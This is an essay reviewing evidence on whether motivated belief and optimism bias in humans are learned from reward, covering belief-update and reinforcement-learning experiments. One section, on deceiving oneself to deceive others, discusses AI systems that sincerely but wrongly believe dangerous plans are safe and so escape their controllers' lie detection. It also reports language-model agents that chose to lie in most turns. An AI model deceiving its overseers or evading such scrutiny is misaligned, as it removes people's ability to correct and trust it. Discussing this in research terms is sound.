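# Motivated belief as learned reward-seeking in human brains

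## What motivated belief is and the three processes compared

People often believe things partly because they would like them to be true. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) is Ellen, a student who says her biology class is going well. She avoids looking at her quiz results, saying she already knows she got everything right. She hurries away when the teacher tries to talk to her after class, and she ignores the teacher's email about her performance because she dreads reading it.

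Ellen has a motivated belief, which is a belief that someone holds beyond what the evidence supports, partly because she wants it to be true or gains from holding it. Ellen is also deceiving herself, which means she sincerely holds a motivated belief against evidence that she has or could easily get, in her case by opening the email. Optimism bias means overestimating one's chances of good outcomes or underestimating one's chances of bad ones, whatever the cause. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, cites a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. At least 44% of those surveyed must be wrong, but the number doesn't show which ones, or whether they were wrong out of vanity or because they knew their own work better than their colleagues'.

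A motivated belief can be unpleasant. A jealous husband may convince himself on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, even though he doesn't want it to be true. Perhaps the belief keeps him vigilant, or perhaps he would rather suspect her wrongly than be fooled. Something similar may happen in chronic worriers. *Trait-anxiety and belief updating* (Solovey, Usaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory on which anxious people expect the worst so that bad news won't shock them. On this theory, when the worst doesn't happen, their relief reinforces the worrying.

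Researchers disagree about how much motivation contributes to belief. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, finds the evidence for a contribution compelling but calls the debate far from settled. Sceptics think that prior expectations and new evidence, sometimes badly processed, account for what people believe. If Ellen had earned top marks for years, she might expect another one without wishing for it, but the unread email makes this explanation look weak.

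Philosophers also disagree about whether self-deception requires an intention to deceive oneself. Intentionalists model it on lying to someone else, so Ellen would have to know she is failing and set out to make herself believe otherwise. It's hard to see how she could fall for her own trick, so some intentionalists, including Donald Davidson, propose that the mind is divided. Alfred Mele thinks none of this is necessary. On his account, roughly, a person deceives herself if her desires bias how she treats the evidence and this leads her to a false belief, even though the evidence she had pointed the other way. (Mele later added that she consciously suspects the truth and mistakes her own reasoning for sound.) His example is a philosopher who still thinks her paper is excellent while she reads a journal's accurate criticisms of it. Intentionalists object that strong desires often fail to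 bias belief, and that an intention would explain why they bias it only sometimes. Still, Mele's account is easier to combine with a theory of learning, since learning can change how people handle evidence without their intending it.

### How beliefs should change, and how expectations do

To call a belief distorted, one needs a standard for what the evidence supports. The usual standard is Bayesian updating, which uses probability theory to determine how much the evidence should change a belief. Suppose Ellen is 80% sure that she is passing a class, and her teacher sends a worried email to 60% of failing students and 15% of passing students. Out of 100 students in Ellen's position, 80 are passing and 12 of those get the email, while 20 are failing and 12 of those get it too. If Ellen gets the email, the probability that she is passing is therefore 12 out of 24, or 50%. If she only comes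 down to 70%, she has updated too little.

Suppose the teacher instead sends praise to 60% of the passing students and 15% of the failing ones. Then 48 passing students and 3 failing ones receive it, so Ellen should raise her estimate to 48 out of 51, or about 94%. The two emails are equally informative, because each is four times as likely in one group as in the other. Yet a perfect Bayesian moves 30 points after the warning and only 14 after the praise, because she was already fairly confident.

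This makes it harder to measure asymmetric updating, which means changing a belief more after good news than after equally informative bad news. Someone whose belief shifts 14 points after each email looks even-handed but is discounting the bad news.

Psychologists often use a simpler rule that involves no explicit probabilities:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

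The prediction error is the difference between what happened and what the person expected. The learning rate is the fraction of that error that she adds to her expectation. A player who expects 5 points from a game, receives 9, and has a learning rate of 0.25 now expects 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 6 points.

If the learning rate is the same for good and bad surprises, the expectation ends up hovering around the true average. With unequal rates it doesn't. Say the game pays 9 or 1 equally often, so that the average is 5, and the player has a learning rate of 0.25 for pleasant surprises and 0.10 for unpleasant ones. Her expectation, call it V, stops drifting where the upward and downward steps balance:

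0.25 × (9 − V) = 0.10 × (V − 1)

This makes V about 6.7. She can play for years and still expect nearly 7 points from a game that gives 5.

### Selection, reward and gradients

The processes that might produce a believer like this act on very different things. Genetic selection changes a population's genes over generations because some variants leave more offspring. Its signal is the number of surviving offspring, a single total for each life that combines the effects of everything the person did and believed. Selection takes one step per generation. No gene encodes Ellen's opinion of her biology marks, so selection can at most build brains that lean toward opinions of that kind.

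Reward learning, or reinforcement learning, happens inside one brain within one lifetime. When things go better or worse than a person expected, the connections between her neurons change in strength, which changes what she tends to do next. Whatever preceded a better-than-expected outcome becomes more likely to recur. These signals arrive all day, often within seconds of the act. Her children don't inherit what she learned, though they may pick some of it up by watching her.

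Engineers use gradient training to make neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. A network's behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. The training program scores the network's output, either with a loss (lower is better) or with a reward (higher is better), calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score, and makes those changes. It repeats this many thousands of times or more. In pretraining, a language model's loss measures only how well it predicts the next piece of text. Rewards for pleasing a user or solving a problem usually come afterwards.

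### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The best-known evolutionary account of self-deception comes from the biologist Robert Trivers. *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, a Scientific American interview with Trivers, begins with the puzzle of how a brain that makes errors about itself could have helped our ancestors. People think they are more moral and more capable than average, and less likely to fall ill.

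Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others better. Liars give themselves away, for instance by a raised voice, vague wording or fidgeting. Someone who believes her own story shows no such signs, because she doesn't think she is lying. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, added that she is also spared the mental effort of keeping the truth and the story apart, and that others may punish her less if they discover the falsehood. Flattering beliefs about themselves also let people show more confidence than is warranted, which von Hippel and Trivers think brings many social benefits. They suggest that one mind can be both deceiver and deceived because the accurate information may survive in unconscious memories or attitudes while the conscious ones carry the false version.

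Trivers's hypothesis is about genetic selection, so it requires that self-deception led to more offspring. But the same advantage could also reinforce self-deception through learning. If sincere people get their way more often, a child who comes to believe her own excuses benefits right away, and reward learning could strengthen the habit without any inborn tendency toward it. Evidence that self-deceived people persuade better would therefore support Trivers on what self-deception is good for, but would not show which process produced it.

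Some everyday cases fit Trivers's social explanation badly. The forum post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes someone playing the computer game Civilization alone at ten in the evening, who knows it's time for bed but finds that this turn isn't a natural stopping point. Nobody else is there to fool. People also make up excuses when an apology would plainly serve them better. The post also describes cases that the explanation does suit, such as a person who has kept her partner waiting for hours and would find it easier to defend the delay if she thought it justified. A defender of Trivers could reply that a disposition useful in arguments will also operate in solitude. That's possible, but then solitary cases give no particular support to the social explanation.

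The argument also applies easily to AI, so people who worry about AI have borrowed it. Hendrycks imagines that engineers could read an AI's beliefs and guarantee that it reported them honestly. If the AI sincerely but wrongly believed a dangerous plan was safe for humans, its honest reports would not reveal the danger, and its controllers would be unlikely to stop it. Joe Carlsmith similarly suggests in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that AIs will plausibly face even stronger scrutiny for lies than people do, and that this might favour systems that sincerely but wrongly believe they are aligned (that they have the aims their makers intended). Carlsmith considers this a key reason for developers to use their lie detectors for testing but not train on them.

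More recent evidence shows language-model agents deceiving others without deceiving themselves. *Evolving Deception* (2026) evolved the agents under competition and examined their internal reflections. When nothing steered the agents toward honesty or deceit, Google's Gemini explicitly decided to lie in 80% of turns and Alibaba's Qwen in 60%. This does little to weaken the analogy, because Trivers's argument applies only where conscious liars are likely to give themselves away.

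A more basic problem is that AI developers don't generally breed their systems. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, notes that evolution searches over ways of learning, and that each new brain starts from scratch and takes billions of learning steps before evolution takes one. Ordinary AI training has no such outer search. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, instead compares the human genome to the program code, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and the thinking adult to the trained network, with the engineers who write the code in the place of evolution. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also contrasts the circumstances of hunter-gatherers, who had to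 cooperate, compete and find mates, with those of AIs, which learn from human text and artificial problems.

Buckman takes the opposite view in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. In this view, training corresponds to evolution because both use a lot of time and resources to compress an enormous amount of experience, and lifetime learning corresponds to what a finished model does in use.

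The choice of analogy matters because the human case is weak evidence about a neural network if people believe pleasant falsehoods only because their ancestors had to fool one another. A network has no such ancestors. But if reward learning can produce the same tendency in a single brain, then a process that strengthens whatever preceded reward has produced motivated belief at least once.

### What reward would have to explain

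Unfortunately, "people learned it because it was rewarding" can mean several things, and on some of them the distortion isn't learned at all.

One hypothesis is that the brain's learning rule is biased, giving good outcomes more weight than bad ones. Sharot and Garrett (2016), in *Forming beliefs*, reviewed evidence that people learn from desirable and undesirable information by different rules and mechanisms, and that this difference produces a positive bias in beliefs about oneself. The player who expects 6.7 points is a simple case. She learned her expectation from rewards, but the error in it comes from her unequal learning rates, which she may have had from birth. If so, selection or some accident of brain development caused the distortion, and reward learning only passed it on to her expectation.

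Reinforced thinking is the hypothesis that acts of attention, search and inference grow stronger when they feel good and weaker when they feel bad. Scott Alexander (2022) proposed a version of it in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, and Byrnes (2023) developed another in more detail in *Valence & Beliefs*. Byrnes notes that people don't keep opening an empty wallet and expecting to find it full of cash, because what they see corrects what they predict, whether they like it or not. But they have a good deal of control over where they look. Each time Ellen leaves an email unopened, she escapes some dread, and the escape could strengthen her habit of not opening emails. She might then update correctly on everything she reads and still reach false conclusions, because she reads so little of the bad news. Reinforced thinking is the only one of the three processes in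 which the distortion itself would be a product of reward learning, so a different history of rewards would have given Ellen different habits of thought.

The remaining hypothesis is that beliefs follow belief-based utility, the pleasure or distress of holding a belief, apart from any actions it leads to. Rigoli's model shows how value could override evidence, though it counts all the incentives a person expects from accepting a belief, including practical ones. In the model, the mind computes a Bayesian probability and then picks the belief with the highest expected value, both unconsciously. Suppose someone's evidence supports only a 20% probability that the climate has been changing dramatically. If accepting that idea is worth 10 to her when it's true and 2 when it's false, its expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If the contrary belief has an expected value of only 2, she ends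 up believing in climate change despite the 20% estimate. Such a theory predicts which beliefs people will have, but it doesn't explain how brains came to select beliefs by their value, which could be due to genes or experience.

These hypotheses are hard to test because they overlap. A biased learning rule should produce a bias even when people can't choose what to look at, and the bias needn't grow with practice. Belief-based utility implies a larger bias for beliefs people feel strongly about, and a smaller one when people are paid for accuracy. But someone whose habits of thought had come from reward would probably behave similarly, since strong feelings and payments for accuracy are rewards and punishments. The clearest evidence for reinforced thinking would be that people acquire, over a series of rewards, a bias they didn't have at the start.

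## Estimating one's own risk of illness and accident

Much of the evidence for asymmetric updating comes from the belief update task, in which people estimate their chances of cancer, burglary and other misfortunes, learn how common each one is, and then estimate again. Psychologists have argued for about a decade over whether the results reflect a bias in people or a flaw in the task.

### How the task works

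In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Sharot, Korn and Dolan scanned the brains of 19 people aged 19 to 27 as they did the task. For each of 80 unpleasant events, including Alzheimer's disease, robbery and car theft, participants spent four seconds imagining that it would happen to them and then estimated the likelihood as a percentage. Next they saw the event's base rate, meaning how often it happens to people in similar circumstances, which the researchers took from official statistics and medical sources. In a second session straight afterwards, participants estimated their own risk of each event again.

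The researchers then sorted the trials by whether the base rate was good news (lower than the participant's first estimate) or bad news (higher). Suppose one person puts her risk of cancer at 40%, learns that the base rate is 30%, and lowers her estimate to 31%. Another starts at 10%, learns the same base rate, and raises his estimate to 14%. The first person was off by 10 points and moved 9, while the second was off by 20 and moved only 4.

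The base rates all lay between 10% and 70%, and participants could answer only between 3% and 77%, so that they had as much room to guess too high as too low. On half the trials they estimated the chance that the event would *not* happen, in case people treat high and low numbers differently. The researchers also tested memory at the end, and participants remembered good and bad news equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain why they applied little of the bad news to themselves.

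Fifteen of the 19 participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. On average, each extra point of error brought 0.72 points of extra updating after good news and 0.33 after bad news. This slope was steeper for good news in all 19 people, and it works much like a learning rate.

In the scans, bigger good surprises came with more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus (a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe), the middle of the frontal cortex and the right cerebellum. Activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus fell as bad surprises got bigger. This fall was weaker in the 11 participants who scored above the group's average on an optimism questionnaire than in the 8 who scored below it. The two groups responded alike to good surprises. The more lopsided a participant's updating was, the weaker their response to bad surprises tended to be, though this correlation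 (0.45, p = 0.05) only just reached the usual threshold for significance.

Sharot, Korn and Dolan calculated each surprise by comparing the base rate with the participant's estimate of her own risk, and they never asked what she had thought the base rate was. Their method would therefore record a surprise for someone who already knew that 30% of people get cancer and had reasons to put her own risk at 10%, even though the base rate was not news to her. So this result may not show that the brain fails to register bad news.

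Tali Sharot and colleagues later found that the drug L-DOPA increased people's optimism bias, as Shah (2012) describes in *Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism*. The brain converts L-DOPA into dopamine, a chemical messenger whose bursts and dips seem to signal that an outcome is better or worse than expected. The researchers attributed the increased bias to people updating their beliefs less after bad news.

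This connects the bias to the chemistry of reward more directly than a brain scan can, because the researchers intervened and the bias changed. It doesn't show that people had learned the bias, though. If dips in dopamine help to signal bad news, extra dopamine might make those dips less distinct whether the bias was learned or present from birth.

### Whether a rational person would look biased too

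Punit Shah, who wrote that commentary, later led a critique of the task itself. In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that the asymmetry is a statistical artefact that the task's design and scoring would produce even if participants were perfectly rational. They applied several methods of analysis to five experiments of their own and found no evidence of optimistic updating, though they granted that every available method has important weaknesses.

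Suppose Maria believes that 30% of people like her will be burgled at some point, and she puts her own risk at 20% because she lives on the fourth floor. An experimenter tells her that the true figure for people like her is 25%. This is coded as bad news in the task because 25% is higher than her 20%. But Maria has learned that burglary is rarer than she thought, and she still lives on the fourth floor, so her estimate should go down.

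Bayesian updating determines how far. The calculation uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 20/80, or 0.25:

posterior odds = odds of the true base rate × (odds of own risk ÷ odds of the believed base rate)

The likelihood ratio, in brackets, measures how Maria thinks her risk compares with the average person's. Her own odds are 0.25 and the odds for the base rate she believed in are 30/70, or about 0.43, so her ratio is about 0.58. The true base rate has odds of 25/75, or about 0.33. Multiplying 0.33 by 0.58 gives posterior odds of about 0.19, or a probability of about 16%.

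If Maria gives this rational answer, the task records a bad-news trial on which she moved her estimate 4 points in the wrong direction, so she appears to ignore warnings.

The opposite mistake can happen too. Someone who puts her own risk at 40%, believes the base rate is 30% and learns that it's 35% should raise her estimate to about 46%, but the task would code this as good news. The two mistakes might roughly cancel out if they were equally common, but they probably aren't, because most people think they are safer than average. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), 84% of participants gave lower estimates for themselves than for the population.

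The same experiment partly answers the objection, although it was published two years before the objection was. Its 32 participants estimated both their own risk and the base rate for each of 80 events, so the researchers could sort the trials in two ways. They first compared the true base rate with the participant's estimate of her own risk, as in the original task, and then with her estimate of the base rate, which would sort Maria's trial correctly. With both methods, participants changed their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad news, so mis-sorted trials can't be the whole explanation.

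Using the second method of sorting, Garrett and Sharot found no reliable asymmetry in people's beliefs about the *population* after allowing for differences such as the number of good-news and bad-news trials. This is roughly what one would expect if wishes drive the bias, since people presumably care less about how often strangers get burgled.

But even when every trial is correctly classified as good or bad news, a rational person can look biased. Suppose someone thinks her odds of getting an illness are half the average, then learns that the base rate is 30%. If she had believed it was 40%, her own estimate should fall from 25% to about 17.6%. If she had believed it was 20%, her estimate should rise from 11.1% to the same 17.6%. She was wrong about the base rate by 10 points in both cases, but her estimate should move 7.4 points after the good news and only 6.5 after the bad. Someone who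 thinks her odds are double the average should show the opposite pattern, moving 11 points after the good news and 12.8 after the bad. Only someone who thinks her risk is average should move equally far both ways.

It matters how people see themselves relative to the average. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, objected that a simulation by Shah and colleagues gave 93% of its 52 simulated participants a likelihood ratio below 1, which makes rational people look optimistic. Among the 32 real participants from 2014, the ratio averaged 1.12, not significantly different from 1.

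On its own, this reply is weaker than it looks, because averages of ratios are misleading. A person who gives herself half the average odds for one event and double for another has a mean ratio of 1.25, even though the two judgments balance out. A better method is to work out, trial by trial, what a Bayesian with each participant's stated beliefs would have answered. Garrett and Sharot did this for the same 32 people and found that they strayed further from the Bayesian answer after bad news than after good.

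Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, ran what is probably the most careful version of the experiment, although it had only 27 participants. On each of 80 trials, a participant estimated the base rate and her own risk, saw what was presented as the actual base rate, and then estimated her own risk again. Her earlier answers stayed on the screen, so she didn't have to remember them. The researchers made up the base rates without telling the participants, so they could randomly assign good or bad news to each event for each person. People with special reasons to think they are safe from car theft, for example, should therefore be about as likely to get good news about it as bad news.

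Participants moved their estimates by an average of 7.5 points after good news and 6.5 after bad news. Bayesians with the same beliefs would have moved 11.0 points after good news and 12.0 after bad, and so would have looked slightly pessimistic. Shah's objection can't explain the participants' optimism, because the artefact would have produced apparent pessimism here. The mean likelihood ratio is also misleading, because it was above 1.5 even though people rated themselves safer than average on 56% of trials.

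Kuzmanovic and Rigoux then compared mathematical models of the updates. A Bayesian model with two additions, one that shrank all updates and one that shrank them more after bad news, fitted much better than the purely rational model. On average, participants moved about 68% as far as Bayes' rule required after good news and 54% as far after bad news. A still simpler model did better again:

update = learning rate × error about the base rate × (1 − distance from average)

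The last term is 0 for someone who considers herself exactly average, and 1 for someone who considers herself as different from the average as the answer scale allows. The learning rate was 0.81 for good news and 0.69 for bad. Maria put herself 10 points below a base rate of 30%. The lowest answer allowed was 1%, which is 29 points below the base rate, so her last term is 10/29, or 0.34. Under this model, she would lower her estimate by 2.7 points if told that the base rate is 25%, and raise it by 2.3 points if told that it is 35%. The Bayesian changes would be 3.7 and 3.9 points, respectively.

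The asymmetry here is much milder than the 0.72 and 0.33 of the original experiment, though the calculations differ. People depart from Bayes more by underreacting to all news than by favouring good news. Some of this underreaction may be reasonable. Sixty per cent of participants understandably thought that some of the base rates looked odd, and anyone who distrusts a number should give it less weight. When the news is random, distrusting all of it equally wouldn't produce an asymmetry, but distrusting bad news more would. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux mention an older idea that people ask whether they *can* believe welcome information, but whether they *must* believe unwelcome information. If that's right, the lower learning rate for bad news is the combined effect of many small acts of doubt, each of which reward could have strengthened. The model fits just as well if the brain automatically gives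 bad news less weight.

The success of a formula from reinforcement learning also doesn't show that participants were learning from reward. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux warn that their simpler model may have performed better only because they didn't measure how certain people were of their beliefs, a measurement that a proper Bayesian model requires.

Some evidence also supports Shah. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compared people with a Bayesian standard and, like Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, found that people generally revise their beliefs too little. But more participants were pessimistic than optimistic, and a sizeable share updated more or less rationally. Shah and colleagues' experiments didn't consistently find larger departures from the Bayesian standard after bad news either.

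### Pleasant events and neutral ones

Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* sums up the objection that the apparent optimism arises because the events people dread tend to be uncommon. If so, the same people should look pessimistic about uncommon *pleasant* events. Shah and colleagues tested this and found the predicted pessimism.

Garrett and Sharot accepted in 2017 that a lopsided set of events can cause such a reversal, and attributed Shah's result to this. When a base rate is 20%, a guess can be 80 points too high but only 20 points too low, so people who guess too high tend to have further to move. For them, learning the base rate is good news if the event is a burglary and bad news if it is a promotion. Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who guessed at random and then moved a random part of the way to the base rate. With the events Shah had used, these participants looked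 optimistic about unpleasant events and pessimistic about pleasant ones in all 1,000 simulated experiments. With base rates spread evenly around 50%, a significant bias appeared only 5% of the time, as expected by chance.

They then ran an experiment with a balanced set of pleasant and unpleasant events. They first asked people whether 100 everyday things, such as laughing at a joke or arguing with a relative, had happened to them in the past four weeks, and used the answers of 227 of them as base rates. Another 142 people did the belief update task for 54 of these events, estimating what would happen in the coming month. This second group updated more after good news than after bad news for both kinds of event, though the difference was small for the pleasant ones.

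Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, followed Shah's design more closely. Their 51 participants judged 40 of Shah's events and saw invented base rates. Shah's team had generated many of its base rates by adding or subtracting a percentage of the participant's own estimate, so people with high estimates saw larger gaps between their estimate and the base rate. Marks and Baines instead added or subtracted between 3 and 25 percentage points regardless of the estimate. In their main analysis, they found a clear bias for unpleasant events and no significant bias for pleasant ones. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* reports the same pattern among its healthy participants.

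The table gives the average update in percentage points after good and bad news. The last column gives the good-news advantage, averaged across the two kinds of event.

| Source | Unpleasant events: good news / bad news | Pleasant events: good news / bad news | Average advantage of good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and Sharot, 2017 | 10.7 / 6.6 | 8.7 / 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Marks and Baines | 7.7 / 3.9 | 5.1 / 4.6 | 2.1 |
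| *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (healthy group) | 12.5 / 8.0 | 7.8 / 7.8 | 2.3 |

None of the three found the reversal we would expect if the bias were purely an artefact. But the results don't look like pure optimism either, since the bias is much larger for unpleasant events. A mixture would fit if the task makes people look more optimistic than they are about unpleasant events and, by the same amount, more pessimistic than they are about pleasant ones. Averaging over the two kinds of event would then cancel the task's effect, leaving a bias of 2.1 to 2.5 points in all three cases, about half of what the unpleasant events alone would suggest.

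This depends on the two pushes being equal, which nobody has shown. Marks and Baines prefer the explanation that people care more about avoiding disasters than about gaining pleasures, and so distort their beliefs about disasters more. They also suggest participants may have been more suspicious of the made-up statistics for pleasant events.

Neutral events should provide a cleaner test, because people have little wish to distort their beliefs about them. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total in *Optimism where there is none*, and reported lopsided updating for neutral events, which optimism can't explain. They also found that the results varied across samples and methods of analysis in ways they couldn't interpret. They concluded that the standard research on optimistic updating has serious flaws.

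In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) disputed nearly all of this. According to their reanalysis, Burton's participants seemed to update more when an event turned out to be less likely than they had thought, but the main statistical test made this look more reliable than it was, because it allowed people to differ in how much they updated but not in how much more they updated in one direction than the other. Burton's team had also left a fourth experiment, with 200 people, out of their combined results. When Garrett and Sharot included it, the effect was no longer significant under three of the four other methods of analysis.

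That last point is only weak evidence that there is no effect, because the three p-values were 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05, and the fourth method gave 0.001. But Garrett and Sharot had another explanation, because Burton's base rates averaged about 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, and a set like that should produce more downward than upward updating by itself.

Garrett and Sharot also collected new data from 100 people, using 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, with base rates between 10% and 70%. Each participant rated about 19 of the events as neutral, and for those events the main test showed no significant difference between upward and downward updating (p = 0.74). Three other analyses of the same data did show significant differences, two in the opposite direction to Burton's and one in the same direction. Garrett and Sharot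 rightly count this as a failure to replicate, but it also illustrates the variability that Burton and colleagues criticized. Unlike Burton's experiments, this one wasn't preregistered.

Both sides now agree that a badly balanced set of events can create false optimism, and the question is whether the original task was balanced. It may have been slightly less balanced than its defenders suggest. The averages that Garrett and Sharot published in 2014 imply a mean base rate of about 31% for the 80 standard events, below the answer scale's midpoint of 40%. But participants' first estimates were off by similar amounts on good-news and bad-news trials (20.4 and 18.9 points), and this balance matters most for the artefact. In the same 2023 experiment, a quarter of the neutral trials would have changed category if the researchers had sorted them by believed base rate, which is more than the "small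 number" of mis-sorted trials they had described in 2017.

A modest asymmetry for unpleasant events seems real, mainly because Kuzmanovic and Rigoux found one where the artefact should have hidden it. But the original experiment probably exaggerated it, and 27 people is a small sample for this conclusion. Repeating their design with a few hundred people, and adding pleasant and neutral events, would provide much stronger evidence.

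### How much the bias varies

The bias is stronger in some people than in others. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, participants with depression changed their estimates by 9.6 points after good news and 10.8 after bad, not a significant difference. For this reason, researchers often exclude volunteers who show signs of depression. Garrett and Sharot excluded 56 of the 200 people who did their 2017 task. The usual figures for the bias therefore describe people without signs of depression, and would probably be lower for the whole population.

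Older adults show a larger asymmetry than younger ones. The bias also seems to depend on circumstances, since a study of 123 people, published in 2025, found that it faded during the COVID-19 pandemic. The subject of the news may matter too. Another team reported in 2025 that people updated their beliefs only slightly more after good news about the climate than after bad, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations (d = 0.16). Kuzmanovic and Rigoux found a d of 0.48 for personal misfortunes. A 2025 experiment on inducing optimism found no asymmetry.

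Some of this variation must be noise. If the true effect is 0.48, an experiment with 27 people will miss it about a third of the time. If it's 0.16, calculated in the same way, researchers would need around 300 people to detect it reliably. A single null result is therefore weak evidence against an effect. Some of the differences between topics and periods could also come from how each team built its version of the task.

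If the variation is real, it counts against the simplest biased learning rule, in which every brain discounts bad news by the same factor at all times. That rule doesn't obviously explain why the bias would weaken during a pandemic or strengthen with age. But an inborn rule could still be adjustable. Genetic selection could have produced both the bias and a tendency to pay more attention to bad news when danger is near. The L-DOPA result suggests that the weight people give to bad news depends partly on their brain chemistry at the time.

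Reinforced thinking can explain the same findings. If people feel better each time they dismiss a bad statistic, the habit should grow over the decades and be stronger in older adults. During a pandemic, dismissing bad news about illness may become harmful or stop being comforting, so the habit should weaken. But brains also change with age for reasons unrelated to habit, and comparing age groups can't separate the two effects, though twin studies of belief updating can help distinguish inherited differences from acquired ones.

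The belief update task can't settle the matter, because nothing good or bad happens to the participants. They read a statistic about a misfortune that may be forty years off, and no outcome shows whether their estimate was right. Sharot, Korn and Dolan suspected that wishes influence beliefs about such hypothetical outcomes more than they influence what people learn from experience, and said they didn't know whether their result would hold for outcomes that people live through. Unequal learning rates do appear in choice tasks, where participants win and lose as they go.

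## Learning which of two symbols pays

People who read a statistic about cancer have reason to want it to be wrong, but they have no such reason to care which of two unfamiliar symbols on a screen pays more money. If they still learn more from good surprises than from bad ones when choosing between symbols, the asymmetry in the belief update task may be a special case of a more basic learning bias.

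Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, looked for this in two experiments, with 50 and 35 people. Each participant saw four fixed pairs of symbols, 24 times per pair, and picked one symbol each time. They had to learn by trial and error how often each symbol paid €0.50. In two of the pairs, one symbol paid 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the third pair both symbols paid 25% of the time, and in the fourth both paid 75% of the time. A participant who didn't win got nothing in the first experiment and lost €0.50 in the second.

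This design avoids much of the dispute over the belief update task because the experimenters set the true probabilities, balanced symbols that rarely paid with symbols that usually did, and had participants experience the outcomes instead of reading about them.

### Fitting two learning rates

The researchers fitted two models to each person's choices. In both, she has an expectation for each symbol and updates it from prediction errors when she chooses that symbol. The simpler model has one learning rate. The other has a rate α⁺ for outcomes that are better than expected and a rate α⁻ for outcomes that are worse. Both models turn expectations into choices with the same formula:

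chance of choosing the left symbol = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((Q_right − Q_left) ÷ T))

Here Q is the expectation for a symbol and T, called the temperature, measures how random the choices are. When the two expectations are equal, she has a 50% chance of choosing each symbol. When T is small, even a slight difference makes her choose the symbol with the higher expectation nearly every time. Fitting a model means finding the learning rates and temperature that make a person's actual choices most probable. Nobody asked the participants what they believed, so the estimated learning rates depend entirely on their choices.

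The model with two rates fitted better in both experiments, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. The average rates were 0.36 for good surprises and 0.22 for bad ones in the first experiment, and 0.45 and 0.18 in the second. The bias was at least as large in the second experiment, where participants could lose money, so it didn't depend on bad outcomes being mild.

But only half of the first group showed it. For 25 of the 50 people, a single learning rate described their choices well enough, and their fitted rates for wins and disappointments were nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.41. The other 25 had average rates of 0.27 for wins and 0.04 for disappointments, so they almost ignored disappointments rather than overreacting to wins. Lefebvre and colleagues advise caution about the exact rates because the two halves also differed in how random their choices were.

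When one symbol was better, both halves of the participants chose it about equally often (78% of the time in the biased half and 74% in the other). They differed more when both symbols paid only 25% of the time. The biased half then chose their favourite symbol 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the other half.

The scans in the first experiment linked the bias to the brain's reward circuits. Activity in the striatum, a deep brain region important for reward learning, rose and fell with the prediction errors, and so did activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Both responses were stronger in the biased half. The more lopsided a person's learning rates, the stronger the response tended to be (a correlation of 0.43 in the striatum and 0.32 in the cortex). But every win in this experiment was also better than expected, so the scans can't separate a stronger response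 to surprise from a stronger response to money.

### What a lopsided learner comes to expect

How wrong would such a person end up? Count a win as 1 and anything else as 0, and suppose a symbol wins with probability p. On a win, the expectation Q rises by α⁺(1 − Q). Otherwise it falls by α⁻Q. As in the game that paid 9 or 1 points, it stops drifting where the average rise and fall balance:

p × α⁺ × (1 − Q) = (1 − p) × α⁻ × Q

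Solving for Q gives

Q = pα⁺ ÷ (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

The two rates affect the learner's expectation only through their ratio, α⁺ ÷ α⁻, which multiplies the true odds of winning. A symbol that pays 25% of the time has odds of 1 to 3. Rates of 0.36 and 0.22 multiply these odds by about 1.6, so the learner expects to win about 35% of the time. The biased half's rates multiply them by 6.75, which raises the expectation to 69%.

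| Group | α⁺ | α⁻ | Expectation for a symbol that pays 25% | Expectation for a symbol that pays 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, everyone | 0.36 | 0.22 | 35% | 83% |
| First experiment, biased half | 0.27 | 0.04 | 69% | 95% |
| First experiment, other half | 0.45 | 0.41 | 27% | 77% |
| Second experiment, everyone | 0.45 | 0.18 | 45% | 88% |

These are the expectations of an imaginary person with each group's average rates, and real participants varied a lot. They are also long-run values, but the biased learner approaches them fairly quickly. Each time she chooses the 25% symbol, her expectation moves, on average, about a tenth of the remaining distance to its long-run value. The biased participants picked their favourite from the poor pair about 17 times. After that many choices, she would be about four-fifths of the way to believing that the 25% symbol usually wins.

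### Free choices, confidence and other animals

In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues then showed 20 people what both symbols paid on each trial. The participants learned more from wins than from losses for the symbol they had chosen, but more from losses for the symbol they had passed over. If they had simply given good outcomes more weight, they should have learned more from wins for both symbols. The best model had two learning rates, a high one for outcomes that supported the choice and a low one for outcomes that counted against it.

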